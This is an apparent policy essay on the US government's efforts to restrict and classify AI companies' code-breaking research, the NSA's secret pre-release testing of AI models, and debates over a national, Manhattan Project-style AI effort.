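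A first look could mean anything from receiving a courtesy copy to holding a veto. In the voluntary review of 1981, authors could ignore the NSA's requests. It is unclear whether AI companies could do the same, because Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography.

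Existing law is poorly suited to the plan. A company's own mathematical research normally falls outside the classification order, the born-secret doctrine and the law on secrecy orders. Export rules come closer to covering it, but the Justice Department's 1978 opinion and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit both cast doubt on using them to stop publication. The government might avoid these problems by paying for the work. If the small team that the NSA wants did its research under a federal contract, officials could classify the results in the ordinary way.

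So far the companies seem to have cooperated without a legal order. They may agree with the NSA, but they also have other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which buys their products and examines their models before release. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers complained that the administration's approach to AI was ad hoc.

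The clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ in large numbers. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Their employers would have to seek exemptions or give the research to American staff. Peter Galison described the same predicament for someone who invents a hydrogen-bomb mechanism without the right clearance. Accidental discovery is more likely in number theory, where a researcher working on another problem might well find something useful against a cipher.

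Classification would also make speaking up riskier. Today, a cryptographer at one of these companies who tells the public which algorithm is weak risks losing their job and perhaps being sued. If the finding were classified, the same disclosure could lead to prison. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that AI's power was outrunning human control (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Fewer people would talk to reporters like this if they held clearances, even if they revealed nothing secret, because the government can withdraw a clearance without bringing a charge.

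### The NSA and other unreleased models

The NSA's interest goes well beyond cryptography. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models and had a key role in a new voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find out why officials keep it quiet.

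Such a regime may well stop dangerous models, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best ones. But other developers need to know why a model failed. When the Soviet ministry that built the Leningrad reactor kept the findings about its 1975 accident to itself, the staff at Chernobyl could not learn from them. If the NSA finds a dangerous behavior in one company's model and does not tell the others, their safety researchers will not know to look for it. The agency may share such findings privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

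### Is the pause worth its cost?

The NSA has a reasonable case for delay. An attack on a cipher in use helps criminals and spies as soon as they learn of it, while replacing the cipher takes years. Even the executive order that President Trump signed in June to speed up replacement gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. If a usable attack became public in 2027, much of the government would still be exposed.

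This is an argument for withholding methods, which Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Stopping the research itself would also require the argument that rivals might steal the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would do this. A pause would leave no new results to steal, but someone who stole the model could do the research with it, so a pause is a poor substitute for protecting the model.

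Sam Altman defended the government's role on different grounds. On a podcast, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He has a point, since the unelected heads of AI companies should not have the last word on a discovery that could expose everyone's bank accounts and private messages. But his argument is a better case for a law debated in Congress than for a private request from an intelligence agency.

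Most outside experts who commented opposed the plan. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies' own experience supports this, since two of them found the weaknesses separately within months. In the 1970s American academics, working without AI, needed about three years to rediscover Clifford Cocks's secret method.

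The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who said that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI is not the same as a lead in code-breaking, and Chinese researchers may not be looking for the same weaknesses. But the government would have to be fairly confident that Chinese researchers are not looking for them before it kept American companies idle for long.

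Blaze (2026), a cryptographer who often criticizes the AI industry, still defended Anthropic's research on November 30, arguing that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agrees, arguing in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found similar views among large technology companies and independent experts.

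The first look is the most troubling of the proposed rules, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If the agency learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could warn users or quietly exploit the flaw. The government's internal procedure for such choices is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks favors secrecy. The agency's conduct over Dual EC, the random number generator with a suspected backdoor, supports his view.

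Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government and let cryptographers discuss the briefings they receive. NIST would be a better choice only if it had more mathematicians of its own, since it relied on the NSA's expertise when it standardized Dual EC. Giving the agency a first look at weaknesses would be much easier to defend if it had to disclose each one by a fixed date.

### Proposals for a national AI project

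Soghoian accused the government of "nationalising" AI research on encryption. Some people have wanted the government to take charge of all advanced AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. He expected AI to surpass humans in nearly all intellectual work within a few years and to give whichever country had it first a decisive military advantage. He argued that no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies. He therefore predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project of some kind, with the leading companies working much as defense contractors do and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He also argued that a comfortable lead, rather than one of only weeks, would make development safer by letting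 a country slow down at the most dangerous stage.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The comparison was misleading, because the mission mainly links the national laboratories' data and supercomputers for scientific research and leaves the AI companies in private hands. According to VandeHei, Trump has since chosen his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

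Critics use the same history to argue the opposite. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, warned in *Are you really in a "race"?* (2022) that Americans had twice rushed to build weapons against rivals who were not racing. Leo Szilard and his colleagues feared a German bomb, but Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, believed the Soviet Union was building a large force of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown only four. Belfield concluded both American efforts mainly sped up dangerous developments. He advised people who think they are in a race to find out whether they really are, to be wary when others stress secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

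Belfield's warning leaves open whether there is a race today. Chinese companies are openly competing with American ones, and if the 90-day estimate is right, they are close behind. In 1943 the United States had no such evidence about Germany. But advocates of a national project need evidence that the Chinese government has a crash program to build superhuman AI, not only that Chinese companies sell competitive models. An American project might also prompt China to start such a program. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond if the United States sought a permanent advantage, and might try to sabotage the effort.

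Belfield's history also makes Szilard look more foolish than he was. In 1939 nobody in America could have known what Germany would decide in 1942, and staying out might have been disastrous if it had decided differently. The more serious failure came in late 1944, when Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no large bomb project and left, but the American project continued.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends heavily on officials listening to safety researchers. A lead over China makes AI safer only if someone inside the project can persuade the people in charge to slow down. But the researchers at his secure site would need clearances, could not take their evidence to the public, and would probably know little about China's progress. If officials told them that China was about to catch up, they would have no way to check. Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that companies do not listen either,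 since he says OpenAI fired him partly over a memo about security. A government project would also have inspectors general and congressional committees, but Thomas Drake and his colleagues at the NSA went to both without stopping the surveillance they objected to.

Belfield assumes that experts have influence to give up. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher had influence in 1943, when they refused to join Los Alamos as soldiers, because they could stay in their existing jobs. AI researchers now have a similar advantage. Someone who thinks OpenAI is careless can move to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or leave and criticize all three, as Jacob Coxon could after working for two of them. If the government merged the companies into one project, a researcher who objected would have no comparable employer to join, and the project would have less reason to make concessions to keep that researcher.
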